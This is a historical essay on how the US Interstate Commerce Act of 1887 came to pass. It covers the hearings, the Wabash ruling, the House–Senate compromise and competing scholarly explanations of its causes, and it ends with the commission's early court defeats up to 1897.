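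The senators on the committee thought that Congress had been right to leave railroads alone in the early years, when the question was "how to get railroads, not how to control them". The country had 23 miles of line in 1830 and more than 125,000 by the end of 1884. The senators listed 18 complaints against the companies, and almost all concerned discrimination between people, places or kinds of goods.

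The worst, in their view, was secret favouritism towards particular shippers. C. M. Wicker, a former railroad official, explained how it worked. Suppose an Iowa town has five or six grain dealers, and a rival railroad a few miles away starts drawing off their grain. The fair response would be to cut the rate for all of them, but a cut given to five dealers soon becomes public. So the railroad secretly gives one "good, smart, live man" three or four cents off per hundred pounds. He can then outbid the other dealers for grain, and he ships all of it on that railroad. Wicker said he had done this for years, and that a new line charging only the agreed rates would soon have no business.

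The senators therefore learned a good deal from the hearings about how rebates worked, but not who was getting them or how much they were worth. Business people understood that only small shippers and the naive paid published rates. Even favoured shippers could not rule out that a competitor was getting a better deal, and several testified that they would give up their advantages if everyone's rates were public and equal.

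The senators also could not tell a fair difference in rates from an unfair one without facts that only the companies had. In one engineer's study of a Jersey City depot, for example, unloading a carload of leather cost 81 cents if it was in rolls and $5.76 if it was in loose sides. To separate fixed costs from other costs, the committee relied on an estimate by Fink, who put the cost of moving the traffic at 35 cents of every dollar that railroads earned. The rest went to interest, dividends, upkeep and general expenses. A company could defend almost any rate by claiming that the shipment was paying its share of that remainder, and the local agent who dealt with shippers usually could not explain the rate.

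John Kernan, chairman of the New York railroad commission, summarised the railroad companies' position for the senators. The companies held that interstate rates were too low, that there was substantially no extortion or unjust discrimination, and that Congress should legalise pools and create a commission that could only give advice. Michigan's commissioners also saw little evidence of abuse, but they acknowledged that ships largely set the price of freight in their state, which had 1,620 miles of shoreline.

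As a remedy, Cullom's committee proposed that companies publish their rates under the direction of a national commission, which would investigate complaints. It rejected rate-setting by legislation as impracticable and left pools for the commission to study. The committee conceded that any law at this stage "must be based upon theory instead of experience". Twelve years earlier, Windom's committee had given the lack of information as a reason to wait. Cullom's committee still did not have the figures, but it recommended a law that would make the companies supply them.

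Members of Congress quoted Adams and Hadley at length in the debates, but many still did not understand that a railroad's costs per ton fall as its traffic grows. One speaker called the Senate's "confession of ignorance" amazing. Haney thinks the ignorance was largely real, although some senators found it convenient to profess. Haney also thinks opinion turned towards a commission because members knew how little they understood, and experts could learn the business after the law had passed.

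### The second deadlock and the Wabash case, 1886

According to MacDonald's *Interstate Commerce Act* (1909), the Senate debated Cullom's new bill from 14 April to 12 May 1886 and passed it by 47 votes to 4. The House took up the subject again in July. On the 30th it chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 134 votes to 104, then passed it by 192 to 41. The Senate refused to accept Reagan's bill, and each chamber appointed negotiators, known as conferees, before the session closed.

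Before they reported, the Supreme Court changed what the states could do in a case about the Wabash railroad. The company had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, and on the same day 25 cents for the same class of goods from Gilman, Illinois, which is 86 miles closer to New York. Illinois law forbade charging more for the shorter trip, and the state's supreme court upheld the law. The company argued that the law regulated interstate commerce, which only Congress could do.

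On 25 October 1886, in *Wabash v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court agreed with the company by six votes to three. Justice Samuel Miller reasoned that trade would suffer enormously if every state along a route imposed its own rates and its own rules on discrimination. Such regulation, he wrote, had to be "of a general and national character". The ruling applied what lawyers now call the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce even where Congress has passed no law. In 1877 the Court had let states regulate railroads within their borders until Congress acted, even if the rules affected trade with other states. Chief Justice Waite, who had written the *Munn* opinion that year, dissented.

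After the ruling, Illinois could still control the rate from Peoria to Chicago but not the rate from Peoria to New York, even for the miles inside Illinois, and no federal law controlled that rate either. Most of the grain at the center of the Midwestern dispute travelled out of state, so the shipments that farmers and merchants cared most about were left unregulated. Haney points out that the railroad had, in effect, appealed to federal authority to escape state control.

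Haney thinks the decision did much to bring about the act of 1887. Poole and Rosenthal, based on the debates, think some bill would have passed anyway. Both chambers had already passed bills by large majorities before the ruling, the Senate in May and the House in July. The ruling made continued deadlock more harmful, because the states could no longer regulate interstate rates while Congress argued.

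### What the conferees agreed

The conferees' bill, which they reported on 15 December 1886, had to settle three main disputes and several smaller ones.

| Issue | House (Reagan) bill, 1886 | Senate (Cullom) bill, 1886 | Act of 1887 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools | Banned | Not banned | Banned, with each day a separate offence |
| Charging more for a shorter haul | Strict ban | Banned under similar conditions, and a commission could make exceptions | Banned under similar circumstances and conditions, and a commission could make exceptions |
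| Enforcement | Courts only | Five-member commission, with federal prosecutors | Commission or courts, as the shipper chose |
| Damages to shippers | Full loss and lawyers' fees | Only the excess over the lowest rate given to others | Full loss and lawyers' fees |
| Passenger traffic | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

The Senate's main concession was on pools. Most members who knew the railroad business wanted to allow them, because a railroad with a guaranteed share of the traffic had less reason to start a rate war or offer secret rebates. Wicker had said the same. Reagan answered that a pool turned several small monopolies into one large one and that nothing would stop its members from raising rates. Both sides had a point. Haney sees more clearly than Congress did that legal pools would require someone to control rates to protect shippers, while a ban might require it to protect the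 railroads from ruinous competition. Congress banned pools and gave nobody the power to set rates.

The long-and-short-haul rule, which barred a railroad from charging more in total for a shorter trip than for a longer one, caused more confusion. Senator Brown of Georgia calculated that if a farmer paid $5 to send ten tons of corn 20 miles to Atlanta, the same rate per mile from Kansas City would come to $250, but no version of the rule required equal rates per mile. Representative Rice of Massachusetts had a better objection. If two railroads join the same cities, one 200 miles long and the other 300, the longer line has to match the shorter one's price to get any through traffic. Under a strict rule, it would have to cut its local rates to that level too, or give up the through traffic.

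The conferees kept the Senate's qualification but extended the rule to more trips. The Senate bill had compared only trips that shared a starting point or a destination. The act covered any shorter trip contained within a longer one, over the same line and in the same direction, but only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". The commission could also exempt a railroad in special cases.

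Members could not agree on what the phrase meant. If competition from ships made San Francisco's circumstances different from Winnemucca's, a railroad could keep charging the Nevada town more without asking the commission; otherwise it needed permission. When senators pressed their conferees for an answer, the conferees said the courts would decide. One House conferee, Crisp, wrote that competition could justify an exception, but Haney finds no evidence that most members thought so. Dibble of South Carolina complained that some members were voting for the wording because they thought it meant one thing, and others because they thought it meant the opposite.

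Reagan gave way on enforcement and accepted a commission. He and his allies saw a commission as a token concession to the public, and preferred courts that people understood and could reach. Cullom argued that a commission would settle many cases without a trial and would prepare the shipper's case at public expense. The act created an Interstate Commerce Commission of five members, no more than three from one party and none with a financial interest in a railroad. It could demand witnesses, books and contracts, with a court's help if necessary, and require detailed annual reports on each company's finances. If a railroad ignored its orders, the commission had to ask a federal court to enforce them.

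The act also required railroads to publish their rates, give ten days' notice of increases and keep all charges "reasonable and just", but it did not expressly give the commission power to set a reasonable rate. Reagan's bill of 1878 had already included the bans on rebates and pools, the long-and-short-haul rule and the requirement to post rates, so the main addition since then was the commission.

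Senator Platt of Connecticut refused to sign the conferees' report, chiefly because it banned pools. The Senate accepted it on 14 January 1887, by 43 votes to 15 in MacDonald's account and 37 to 12 in Haney's. The House accepted it on 21 January by 219 to 41. Congressman Johnson of New York described the bill as one that "practically no one wants and yet everybody will vote for". President Grover Cleveland signed it on 4 February and, according to The Railway Age, announced the five commissioners on 22 March. The act took effect in April, more than five months after the Wabash ruling.

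## What historians and economists say caused the 1887 act

Scholars have disagreed since the 1950s about who was responsible for the Interstate Commerce Act. Historians have named New York merchants, southern and western farmers, and the railroads themselves. Economists and political scientists have studied the House's recorded votes and railroad share prices for evidence. Much of the argument concerns the two bills that Congress combined: John Reagan's House bill, with strict bans enforced by the courts, and Shelby Cullom's Senate bill, with looser rules and a commission.

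### Merchants and farmers

Lee Benson argued in *Merchants, Farmers, and Railroads* (1955) that the merchants of New York City did more than any other group to bring about the act. The railroads between the Midwest and the Atlantic charged less to carry freight to Baltimore and Philadelphia than to New York, and in 1877 they agreed to keep a fixed difference. New York's merchants feared for their export trade, so they got the state assembly to investigate the railroads in 1879, won a state railroad commission in 1882, and pressed for a federal law.

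The testimony that Cullom's committee heard in New York gives this account some support. According to *A Party System Perspective on the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (James 1992), the merchants' organisations, railroad men and experts who testified there generally favoured a commission and a flexible long-and-short-haul rule, and most opposed legal pools. The act matched these views on all three points. But railroad men also wanted the commission and the flexible rule, so the match does not show that the merchants in particular got their way. The merchants' spokesmen were also divided over pools, which Simon Sterne, counsel to the New York Board of Trade, wanted to legalise.

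The merchants are also a poor explanation for the pressure from the House year after year. Poole and Rosenthal count only 18 per cent of the voting members from New York and its neighbours as backing Reagan's bill when the House chose between the two bills on 30 July 1886. They remark that Benson seems simply puzzled that Reagan, the act's main promoter, was a former postmaster general of the Confederacy.

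The political scientist Elizabeth Sanders argued in *Roots of Reform* (1999) that southern and western farmers were the main force behind the act. The farming regions sold raw materials and paid freight charges to companies whose owners lived mostly in the Northeast. Their representatives wanted plain prohibitions that a court could enforce, and they distrusted commissions, which they expected the industrial regions to influence. On this view, the farming regions accepted a commission in order to get a law at all. The voting in January 1885 fits this view well. House Democrats, who were strongest in the South, opposed a commission by 112 to 23, and Republicans supported one by 70 to 10.

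The western half of Sanders's argument is weaker. Members from Iowa, Kansas, Minnesota, Missouri and Nebraska split almost evenly between the two bills in 1886, and none of the few Far West members who voted chose Reagan's.

Farming districts also voted differently depending on their representative's party. Three days before the main vote, Republicans tried to replace Reagan's bill with Cullom's. James found that, among midwestern districts in the top third of the country for farm output, those with Republican members backed Cullom's bill by 56 percentage points, while those with Democratic members opposed it by 57. Manufacturing districts in the Northeast showed the same split, with Republicans 67 points in favour of the motion and Democrats 35 points against. Farmers' interests can hardly have differed that much between neighbouring districts, so party must account for a good deal of the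 gap.

### What the railroads wanted

Gabriel Kolko, a socialist historian, argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads themselves were the most important advocates of federal regulation. Courts would not enforce pool agreements, so a railroad risked little by cheating on one. The pools kept collapsing into rate wars, and in Kolko's account the companies turned to the federal government to stop them. He pointed out that few of the railroad men who testified to the House in 1882 opposed all legislation.

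The economist George Hilton made an economic argument for this view in *The Consistency of the Interstate Commerce Act* (1966), where he interpreted much of the act as support for railroad cartels. A cartel fails when its members can cut prices secretly. If every railroad has to publish its rates, give notice of changes and stop paying rebates, each can see what its rivals are charging, and secret price cutting becomes a crime. The obvious problem with this interpretation is that the act banned pools. James adds that if the railroads had controlled Cullom's committee, its bill should have legalised pools, which they wanted most, but it did not.

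Robert Harbeson, an economist who reviewed Kolko's argument in 1967, objected that railroad support does not make a law bad for the public. Rate wars also harmed shippers, because rates swung unpredictably and the railroads recovered their losses by charging more in towns served by only one line. A rule against secret rebates could help both an honest railroad and a small grain dealer. This is a fair objection to calling the act regulatory capture, but it does not settle Kolko's claim that the railroads were behind it.

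Robert Bradley and Roger Donway, writing for Econlib in 2015, attacked the factual claim. They defend free markets and had their own reasons to object to Kolko, but their main complaints are about quotations and sources that a reader can check:

- Kolko wrote that a lawyer for the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad had apparently drafted the 1876 bill against rebates. His source relied on an anonymous column in a Chicago newspaper, printed four years later. The column also said that the railroad's representative supported the principles of Reagan's bill in 1880, but a Philadelphia paper reported the same day that he had given the bill a severe "pounding".
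- Kolko quoted Albert Fink, who managed the main eastern pool, as telling the House in 1882 that the first step should be to legalise pools. Fink had said that this should be the first step if voluntary efforts failed and Congress had to act. On the next page of his testimony he said that it was better for the government not to interfere yet, "and perhaps not at any time".
- Charles Francis Adams, by then president of the Union Pacific, began his Senate testimony in 1885 by recommending a commission that could only investigate. He accepted a little more when the senators made clear that this was not enough.

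Bradley and Donway conclude that railroads made many of their proposals as concessions because they feared something worse. That seems the better reading of Fink and Adams. It also fits the testimony of the chairman of New York's railroad commission, who told Cullom's committee that the companies wanted legal pools and a commission that could only advise, neither of which the act gave them.

Edward Purcell's article *Ideas and Interests* (1967) found that businessmen favoured regulation if existing rates hurt them and opposed it if the rates helped them, rather than dividing by any general belief about government. Railroad managers differed among themselves in the same way. This explains why both sides could find businessmen to quote. Purcell argued that many groups that felt threatened by a national market, including some railroads, turned to the federal government for protection. His account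 is probably the most accurate description of business opinion, but it cannot predict which bill would win because there were so many groups on each side.

Rate changes after 1887 have not settled the question. Gilligan and colleagues recount that rates fell on local routes and rose modestly on routes between big cities. Historians cited the fall as evidence that the act protected shippers, or the rise as evidence that it protected railroads. The economist Thomas Ulen argued that demand for transport may have been strong enough to raise long-distance rates without the act.

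### Parties and presidential elections

The political scientist Stephen Skowronek focused on the government rather than interest groups. *Building a New American State* (1982) describes the nineteenth-century United States as a state of courts and parties. The parties distributed jobs and favours, the courts settled disputes, and the national government had few permanent offices with expert staff. Congress had no institution that could turn the demands of merchants, farmers and railroads into a consistent policy, so it put contradictory provisions into one act and left a new commission and the courts to reconcile them.

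This explanation accounts for the vague wording of the long-and-short-haul rule better than any that credits the act to one winning group. It is harder to test than the others because the condition it describes lasted for decades. With the same courts and parties, Congress might have passed an equally muddled act in 1878.

James adds that electoral politics had changed. The Democrats had won the presidency in 1884 for the first time since before the Civil War, and they owed it to New York, which Grover Cleveland carried by little more than a thousand votes. Some of his votes there came from mugwumps, reform-minded Republicans who had deserted their party's candidate. Of 410 New York mugwumps in one study, more than 60 per cent were entrepreneurs or lawyers, and merchants made up over two-thirds of the 99 businessmen. To keep New York, Democratic leaders had reason to give up part of what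 southern farmers wanted and accept a law closer to what New York City's merchants could support.

If James is right, the merchants mattered as much for where they voted as for how hard they lobbied. His argument explains why a party that had voted heavily against a commission later accepted one. Its weak point is the link between the mugwumps and the merchants who campaigned for regulation, which James thinks likely but admits nobody has established.

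### Why legislators might choose a commission

In several papers in the 1980s, the political scientist Morris Fiorina offered the explanation closest to the knowledge explanation. Legislators have to decide what a rule should be and who should apply it. Fiorina argued that if they are unsure what a rule will do, some will want to leave the choice to an agency.

Suppose a strict rule enforced by the courts would certainly cut a farm town's rates by 20 per cent, while a commission would be equally likely to cut them by 40 per cent or not at all. The average cut is the same. A member of Congress who wants a 20 per cent cut will choose the courts. A member who wants 40 per cent, and thinks 20 hardly better than nothing, will prefer the commission for the chance of 40. A friend of the railroads who wants no cut, and thinks 20 per cent nearly as bad as 40, will also prefer the commission. Members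 on either side will prefer the commission if they dislike the strict rule's likely result and don't much mind how far the outcome is from what they want.

Fiorina's second argument is that creating a commission lets members of Congress shift blame. A member may not know whether a rule will help or hurt his constituents. If he votes for a strict rule and it raises their rates, they know whom to punish. If he votes for a commission, he can blame the commissioners and earn thanks by helping constituents with their complaints to the commission.

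Members of Congress had good reason to be unsure how a short-haul rule would affect their districts. Poole and Rosenthal point out that a single district might contain long-haul and short-haul shippers, some who could use a river and others who could not, and some whose freight never left the state. Even a member who had read all of Cullom's report might not have known the overall effect on his district.

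James tested the argument about blame on the January 1885 vote to add a commission to Reagan's bill. Members who had won by less than five percentage points had most to fear from angry voters, so they should have favoured the commission more than members with safe seats. As expected, Democrats with safe seats opposed the commission by a margin of 54 points and those with marginal seats by 27. Among Republicans the difference was small and in the opposite direction, with safe members in favour by 53 points and marginal members by 48.

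Fear of blame may therefore have softened some Democrats' positions, but the disagreement over the commission was mostly between the parties. Members of both parties were about equally ignorant, so ignorance alone would not explain the party split. Republicans seem to have expected a commission to be gentler with railroads than a strict rule enforced in court.

Stephenson (2006), in *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power*, describes the risks of this choice differently. Agencies tend to be consistent across issues but change course over time, while courts change slowly but vary from issue to issue. A legislator who fears a change of government will therefore tend to prefer courts. That may partly explain why Reagan, who had watched railroads wear down state commissions, wanted courts to enforce his rules. Republicans in 1885 voted for a commission even though an incoming Democratic president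 would appoint its members, so control of the commission cannot have been their main concern.

### Two chambers, several interests and railroad shares

Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast argued in *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989) that the act benefited both railroads and other groups, especially short-haul shippers, and that no single group had to be behind it. They attributed this mix of benefits to how Congress works. A committee can block a bill its members dislike, and a bill must win a majority in two chambers where the same interests are not equally strong.

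In the model, members of Congress care about the prices of long and short hauls. Railroads wanted both prices high, so they opposed the pool ban and the short-haul rule and preferred a commission to strict rules enforced by the courts. Shippers in farm towns and shippers in big cities both opposed pools and a commission, but they disagreed about the short-haul rule, which would lower rates for farm towns and might raise rates between big cities. Farm-town shippers were strong in the House and railroads were strong in the Senate, so a bill had to offer something to each group to pass both chambers.

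James doubts that the committees behaved as the model requires, because the House commerce committee produced very different bills from one Congress to the next. Its bill in the Congress of 1883 to 1885 banned pools and provided for a commission but omitted the short-haul rule, a combination that suited long-haul shippers. In the next Congress, it reported Reagan's bill. If the committee had represented shippers in farm towns, its earlier bill should have included the rule that helped them most.

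The same economists also asked whether investors thought the act would help the railroads. A strict short-haul rule lowers local rates but can also raise through rates, so a railroad's profit may rise or fall. The invented railroad described earlier hauls 20 carloads a day from its one farm town. If the town's rate can be no higher than the through rate, every dollar the railroad takes off the through rate may also cost it $20 a day on the town's traffic. It then has less reason to start a price war, even without an agreement with its rivals, and through rates rise. If competition between the cities is so fierce that no single railroad can affect the through rate, only the local rate changes and the railroad's profit falls.

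To find out which effect investors expected, Gilligan and colleagues collected monthly share returns from 1884 to 1888 for coal companies, which shipped mostly over short hauls, and for five regional groups of railroads. They estimated how each group's returns usually moved with the stock market, pig-iron output, bank clearings and prices. They then measured how far returns departed from that pattern in October and November 1886, around the Wabash ruling, and in April and May 1887, when the commission began to apply the short-haul rule.

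Around the ruling, southern railroad shares returned about 10 percentage points a month more than the model predicted, and coal shares about 9. The main lines between Chicago and the East returned about 3 points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they gained nearly 8 points a month in the spring of 1887. The Iowa lines, a group that included the Wabash company, gained almost nothing from the ruling. No group of railroads lost in either period.

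The gains were larger in regions where railroads earned a high return on capital, which the study took as a sign of local monopoly. They were no larger where cartels had been breaking down. This counts against Hilton's theory, because railroads there would have gained most from help in keeping rates up. But the comparison rests on only five groups of railroads.

The 1886 figures are also hard to interpret because the ruling freed railroads from state control of interstate rates, and their shares might have risen for that reason alone. In that case, the Iowa and Illinois lines, which had the most active state regulators, should have gained most. But the study, which used farmland value to measure farmers' influence on state regulators, found smaller gains where farmland was more valuable. Coal shares also rose, which suggests that investors expected more than the end of state regulation, since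 coal companies were shippers and some had lost protection. Even so, other news may have affected returns over the two months.

The 1990 published version of the study was more cautious than the 1987 working paper. Gilligan and colleagues reported that the commission's early rulings on the short-haul rule had reduced some of the railroads' gains. They acknowledged that this did not fit the idea that the rule was an important mechanism of early regulation. The evidence still supports their broader claim that investors did not see the act as a defeat for the railroads.

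### Lasting coalitions

Poole and Rosenthal thought that all of these accounts paid too much attention to railroads. Members of Congress voted on hundreds of subjects, and their votes on one tended to predict their votes on others. This pattern reflects the lasting divisions of party and region that the coalition explanation relies on.

They measured the divisions with a computer program that places every member on a two-dimensional map. Each recorded vote is a line across the map, and the program predicts that members on one side will vote yes and those on the other no. It adjusts the lines and the members' positions in turn until its predictions stop improving. A member who served three terms cast about 900 votes, so a few railroad votes hardly affect his position.

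In the 1880s the main dimension of voting in Congress ran from southern Democrats at one end to Republicans from the business districts of the Northeast at the other. A second, much weaker dimension separated farming districts from cities. Members also divided along the main dimension over the gold standard and silver coinage. Abram Hewitt, a New York Democrat, complained in December 1884 that the same majority that had forced silver on the country was now attacking its commerce with a railroad bill.

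The test case was the vote of 30 July 1886 between Reagan's bill and Cullom's. Reagan's side won by 134 to 104, so guessing that every member voted with the majority would have been right 56 per cent of the time. Poole and Rosenthal tried to predict the votes more accurately in three ways: from the five economic variables of Gilligan and colleagues, from the members' positions on the map, and from both together. The five variables were railroad capital, the return on it, the value of farmland, whether a district was a rail centre, and whether it lay north and west of Chicago.

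| What the prediction uses | Votes predicted correctly | Votes predicted wrongly | Share of the first row's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority side only | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Economic variables | 81% | 19% | 57% |
| Long-term voting positions | 92% | 8% | 82% |
| Both | 96% | 4% | 91% |

The last column is the fairest measure because it shows how much each set of variables improves on guessing, which is right 56 per cent of the time. The economic variables are right 81 per cent of the time, so they remove 25 of the 44 points of error, or 57 per cent. The voting positions remove 36 points, or 82 per cent. Of the 238 members, the economic variables put about 45 on the wrong side, the voting positions about 19, and the two together about 10.

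The economic variables still help, because adding them to the positions halves the errors. But adding the positions to the economic variables removes almost four-fifths of the errors. A simpler statistical method in Poole and Rosenthal's second study gave 81, 90 and 94 per cent, which makes no important difference.

One objection is that the positions are partly circular, since they are calculated partly from votes on railroads. Poole and Rosenthal recalculated them with one dimension and only the first 161 usable votes of that Congress, four of which were about railroads. The new positions predicted 87 per cent of the votes on the two bills, the same as the first dimension of the full map. A better objection is that the economic variables are crude. Three of the five are averages for a whole state, and a congressman from Buffalo did not represent the average New Yorker. Poole and Rosenthal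 accept that better data might help, but point out that a district's vote could change completely when its seat changed party. Republicans took 43 seats from Democrats in the election of 1884, though the farms and railroads in those districts were much the same as before.

The regional pattern of the votes does not rule out economic interests, because the lasting divisions between regions had economic causes. The South was poor, northern investors increasingly owned its railroads, and one of the country's most successful railroad pools operated there. Members from the former Confederacy voted 57 to 4 for Reagan's bill, which would have lost by 100 to 77 without them. Yet House debates were mostly about freight between Chicago and New York and hardly mentioned southern routes. Poole and Rosenthal suggest that nobody needed to persuade the South, so speakers concentrated on midwestern members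 who might vote either way.

Their evidence does count against the narrow form of the interest explanation, in which each member works out how a clause will affect his district's freight rates and votes accordingly. Roughly the same members opposed each other in the votes on rebates, the short-haul rule and the commission, whereas on this explanation the House should have divided differently on each. The final vote also contradicted Gilligan and colleagues' expectation that railroad interests would favour the compromise, since members from states with more railroad capital and higher railroad profits were less likely to vote for it.

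Members had not always divided so neatly. In 1874 the House's first railroad bill passed with the support of 116 Republicans and only 5 Democrats. When Reagan's bill first passed, in December 1878, Democrats favoured it by 69 to 49 and Republicans by 68 to 55, and the map removed only 19 per cent of the errors on that vote. It removed 25 per cent across the three railroad votes of 1878, compared with 71 per cent in the votes of 1884 and 1885.

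Some caution is needed about the early figures because they come from a handful of votes, several of them on whether to take up the bill. Procedural votes and final votes fitted the map badly in 1886 too. The Democrats' growing unity is a simpler sign that something had changed. On final passage, they voted 69 to 49 in 1878, 121 to 26 in January 1885, and 125 to 5 in July 1886.

An amendment to the railroad bill tested that unity in December 1884. James O'Hara, a Black Republican from North Carolina, proposed that the bill forbid racial discrimination against passengers. O'Hara had a record of supporting civil rights and may well have been sincere, but the amendment also threatened southern support for the bill. It passed by 134 to 97, with northern Democrats in favour by 46 to 30 and southern Democrats against by 65 to 2. Reagan immediately got the House to adjourn. Over the next two days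 enough northern Democrats changed sides to pass an amendment allowing "separate but equal" accommodation, by 132 to 124. They kept the coalition for railroad regulation together by giving up equal treatment for Black passengers.

### Did the Wabash ruling cause the act?

Fiorina called the Supreme Court's ruling in October 1886 a "bombshell" and thought that without it the House and Senate would have kept disagreeing into future Congresses. Gilligan and colleagues agree, and report that the *New York Times* urged national legislation two days after the ruling and by 10 December had little doubt that the bill would pass. On this view, the loss of state protection should have made the shippers' representatives more willing to compromise.

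Kolko denied that the ruling was the crucial catalyst. Both chambers already wanted legislation, he wrote, and "the only question was the form". Poole and Rosenthal agree with him. James also doubts the claim and says that scholars have repeated it without examining it.

Recorded votes cannot show how much the Supreme Court's *Wabash* ruling contributed to the act. The House chose between Reagan's bill and Cullom's in July 1886, then between the compromise and no law in January 1887. Both the ruling and the compromise came between those votes, so members faced a different choice as well as a different legal situation. The House never voted on the same two choices before and after the ruling, which a researcher would need to measure its effect.

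The evidence other than the votes is mixed. Kolko does not address the deadlock of early 1885 in his reply, when a disagreement about form stopped a law from passing. But the chambers had only a few weeks to negotiate in 1885, whereas in 1886 they appointed their negotiators in the summer and had until the following March. Poole and Rosenthal judge that the Senate got more of what it wanted in the compromise. This fits the view that the ruling had weakened the House's position, although a party trying to please New York might have conceded the same points.

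The ruling probably made agreement more likely and may have brought it forward. Even if Congress would have failed again in 1887 without it, the ruling explains only when the deadlock ended. It came twelve years after the House first voted for regulation, so it cannot have caused that delay.

### What the act contained and why it came when it did

Many of these studies are about whose interests the act served, which does not explain why it passed in 1887. A grievance that existed in both 1877 and 1887 can explain a clause in the act, but not the date it passed.

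| Account | What it explains in the act | What it offers on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Benson | The commission and the flexible short-haul rule | A campaign that began in the 1870s |
| Kolko and Hilton | Published rates and the ban on rebates | Rate wars, which had also occurred in the 1870s |
| Sanders | The ban on pools and the distrust of commissions | Farmers' complaints, which were older still |
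| Skowronek | Contradictions and vague wording | Little, since weak institutions were a constant |
| James | Why Democrats accepted a commission | Close presidential elections, especially that of 1884 |
| Fiorina | Why some members preferred a commission | The Wabash ruling |
| Gilligan and colleagues | Benefits for both shippers and railroads | The Wabash ruling |
| Poole and Rosenthal | Who supported which bill | A stable majority in the House by 1884 |

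Lawmakers' uncertainty about railroads helps explain why the act created a commission, but it explains the act's timing less well. The Senate first passed a commission bill in February 1885, before Cullom's committee had held a hearing, so the committee's inquiry cannot have persuaded the Senate to act.

Constitutional doubts mattered most in the early years. Poole and Rosenthal report that many members believed Congress could not regulate companies that the states had chartered. The belief was so strong that Congress left railroads alone during the Civil War even when they were plainly hindering the army. Reagan doubted that Congress had the power until the Supreme Court upheld Illinois's grain elevator law in March 1877, and the House passed his bill at the end of the following year. His change of mind supports the constitutional explanation. But the House had passed a rate bill three years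 before the ruling, and the 1887 act took another ten years after Reagan had made up his mind.

Party control explains more of those ten years. Republicans, whom the railroads generally supported, held the presidency and both chambers until the mid-1870s. They regained the House in 1881, and their commerce committee refused to report Reagan's bill. Democrats won the House back in 1882 and were by then much more united on the subject than in 1878. Republicans still held the Senate, so a federal law could pass only if they wanted one of their own. James suggests they may have wanted one because a no vote could look to constituents like a vote against any regulation. For that reason, Republican leaders in the House tried to arrange the voting in July 1886 so that members could vote yes to Cullom's bill.

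The coalition explanation therefore fits the timing best, though the Wabash ruling helps explain the final step. Poole and Rosenthal show that railroad regulation came to line up with the lasting divisions in the House between 1878 and 1884. They concede that nobody has adequately explained how an issue comes to do this, so their evidence is firmer on when the majority formed than on why.

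## How courts and Congress left the railroad commission weak, 1887-1910

The Interstate Commerce Commission began work in the spring of 1887 but could not set binding railroad rates until 1906. The act that created it required rates to be reasonable but did not make clear what the commission could do about unreasonable ones.

### Orders without force

The commission could order a railroad to stop breaking the act, but the order had no force until a federal court backed it. The commission therefore had to win any seriously contested case again in court.

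The act required judges to treat the commission's findings as "prima facie evidence", which should stand unless the other side disproved them. According to Merrill (2011), in *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model*, this helped the commission less than one would expect because federal judges treated suits over its orders as new trials and let the railroads bring new evidence. A company could therefore save its best evidence for court, and then show that the commission had decided without it. The average case took four years to reach a final judgment.

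The commissioners were also cautious. In the first few years they ruled for the railroads in most cases and approved many exemptions from the short-haul rule, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. Some railroad lawyers were content with this. In December 1892 Richard Olney, a private attorney who later became US attorney general, wrote to Charles Perkins of the Burlington railroad that the commission could be of great use to the companies because it satisfied the public demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

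### Witnesses who would not answer

The first serious loss in the Supreme Court concerned evidence. A federal grand jury in Chicago was investigating secret rates on grain and asked Charles Counselman, a grain dealer, whether he had paid less than the published rate. Saying yes would have been a confession, because the law punished shippers who took secret rates as well as the railroad officials who gave them. Counselman refused to answer, and a judge had him taken into custody.

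In *Counselman v. Hitchcock*, decided on 11 January 1892, the Supreme Court held that Counselman did not have to answer questions. An existing statute already stopped prosecutors from using a witness's testimony against him but, as the Court explained in 1943, it did not stop them from using that testimony to find other evidence and convict him. The Court held that a witness could be made to answer only if he had complete immunity from prosecution. John Reagan's bill of 1878 had offered witnesses the same limited protection as the statute, so the problem went back to the earliest plans for exposing rebates.

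Congress fixed this problem in February 1893, only thirteen months after the ruling, by giving complete immunity to witnesses in Interstate Commerce Act cases. The Supreme Court upheld the new law in 1896 by five votes to four. The Court had also ruled in 1894 that federal judges could enforce the commission's demands for witnesses and documents. By the mid-1890s the commission's power to investigate was therefore fairly secure, but it could still do little with what it learned.

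### The power to set future rates

The commission lost its claim to set rates in two cases. The first concerned Social Circle, a small town in Georgia. Shipping goods from Cincinnati to Augusta cost $1.07 per hundred pounds, but shipping them to Social Circle, 119 miles short of Augusta on the same line, cost $1.37. According to the U.S. Supreme Court report of the case, the Georgia Railroad received 28.4 cents for carrying the Augusta goods 171 miles beyond Atlanta, and 30 cents for carrying the Social Circle goods 52 miles. In 1896 the Court upheld the commission's order against charging more for the shorter haul. But the commission had also set a maximum rate from Cincinnati to Atlanta, and the Court found nothing in the act that allowed it to do so.

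The second case, known as the Maximum Freight Rate case, was much larger. Merchants' groups in Cincinnati and Chicago had complained about rates to the South, and in May 1894 the commission set maximum rates that more than twenty companies could charge for carrying six classes of goods to places such as Atlanta and Chattanooga. The companies did not comply. On 24 May 1897 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the commission could judge whether a rate already charged was reasonable, but could not set future rates. Justice David Brewer wrote that judging a past rate was a judicial act, while setting a future one was a legislative act, a power Congress could hand over only in plain words.

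Brewer had good evidence that Congress knew how to give a commission explicit power to set rates. He quoted the laws of eleven states, from Alabama to South Carolina, that directed their commissions to "make", "fix" or "establish" rates, and most of these laws were older than the federal act. The federal act let a company raise its rates on ten days' notice, which made little sense if a commission had fixed them. He also found that the commissioners had written in July 1887, a few months after taking office, that they had no general power to make rates.

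The commission's best argument for its power to set rates was that nobody could enforce a duty to charge reasonable rates without deciding what a reasonable rate was. Suppose a railroad charged 40 cents and the commission thought 30 cents fair. After the ruling, the commission could condemn the 40-cent rate but not set a new one, so the company could then charge 39. The shipper would have to complain again, and at four years per case, ten such cases to reach 30 cents would take forty years. Gordon, in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*, notes that the commission had worked for a decade on the assumption that it could set rates, and that the duty to charge reasonable rates meant little without that power.

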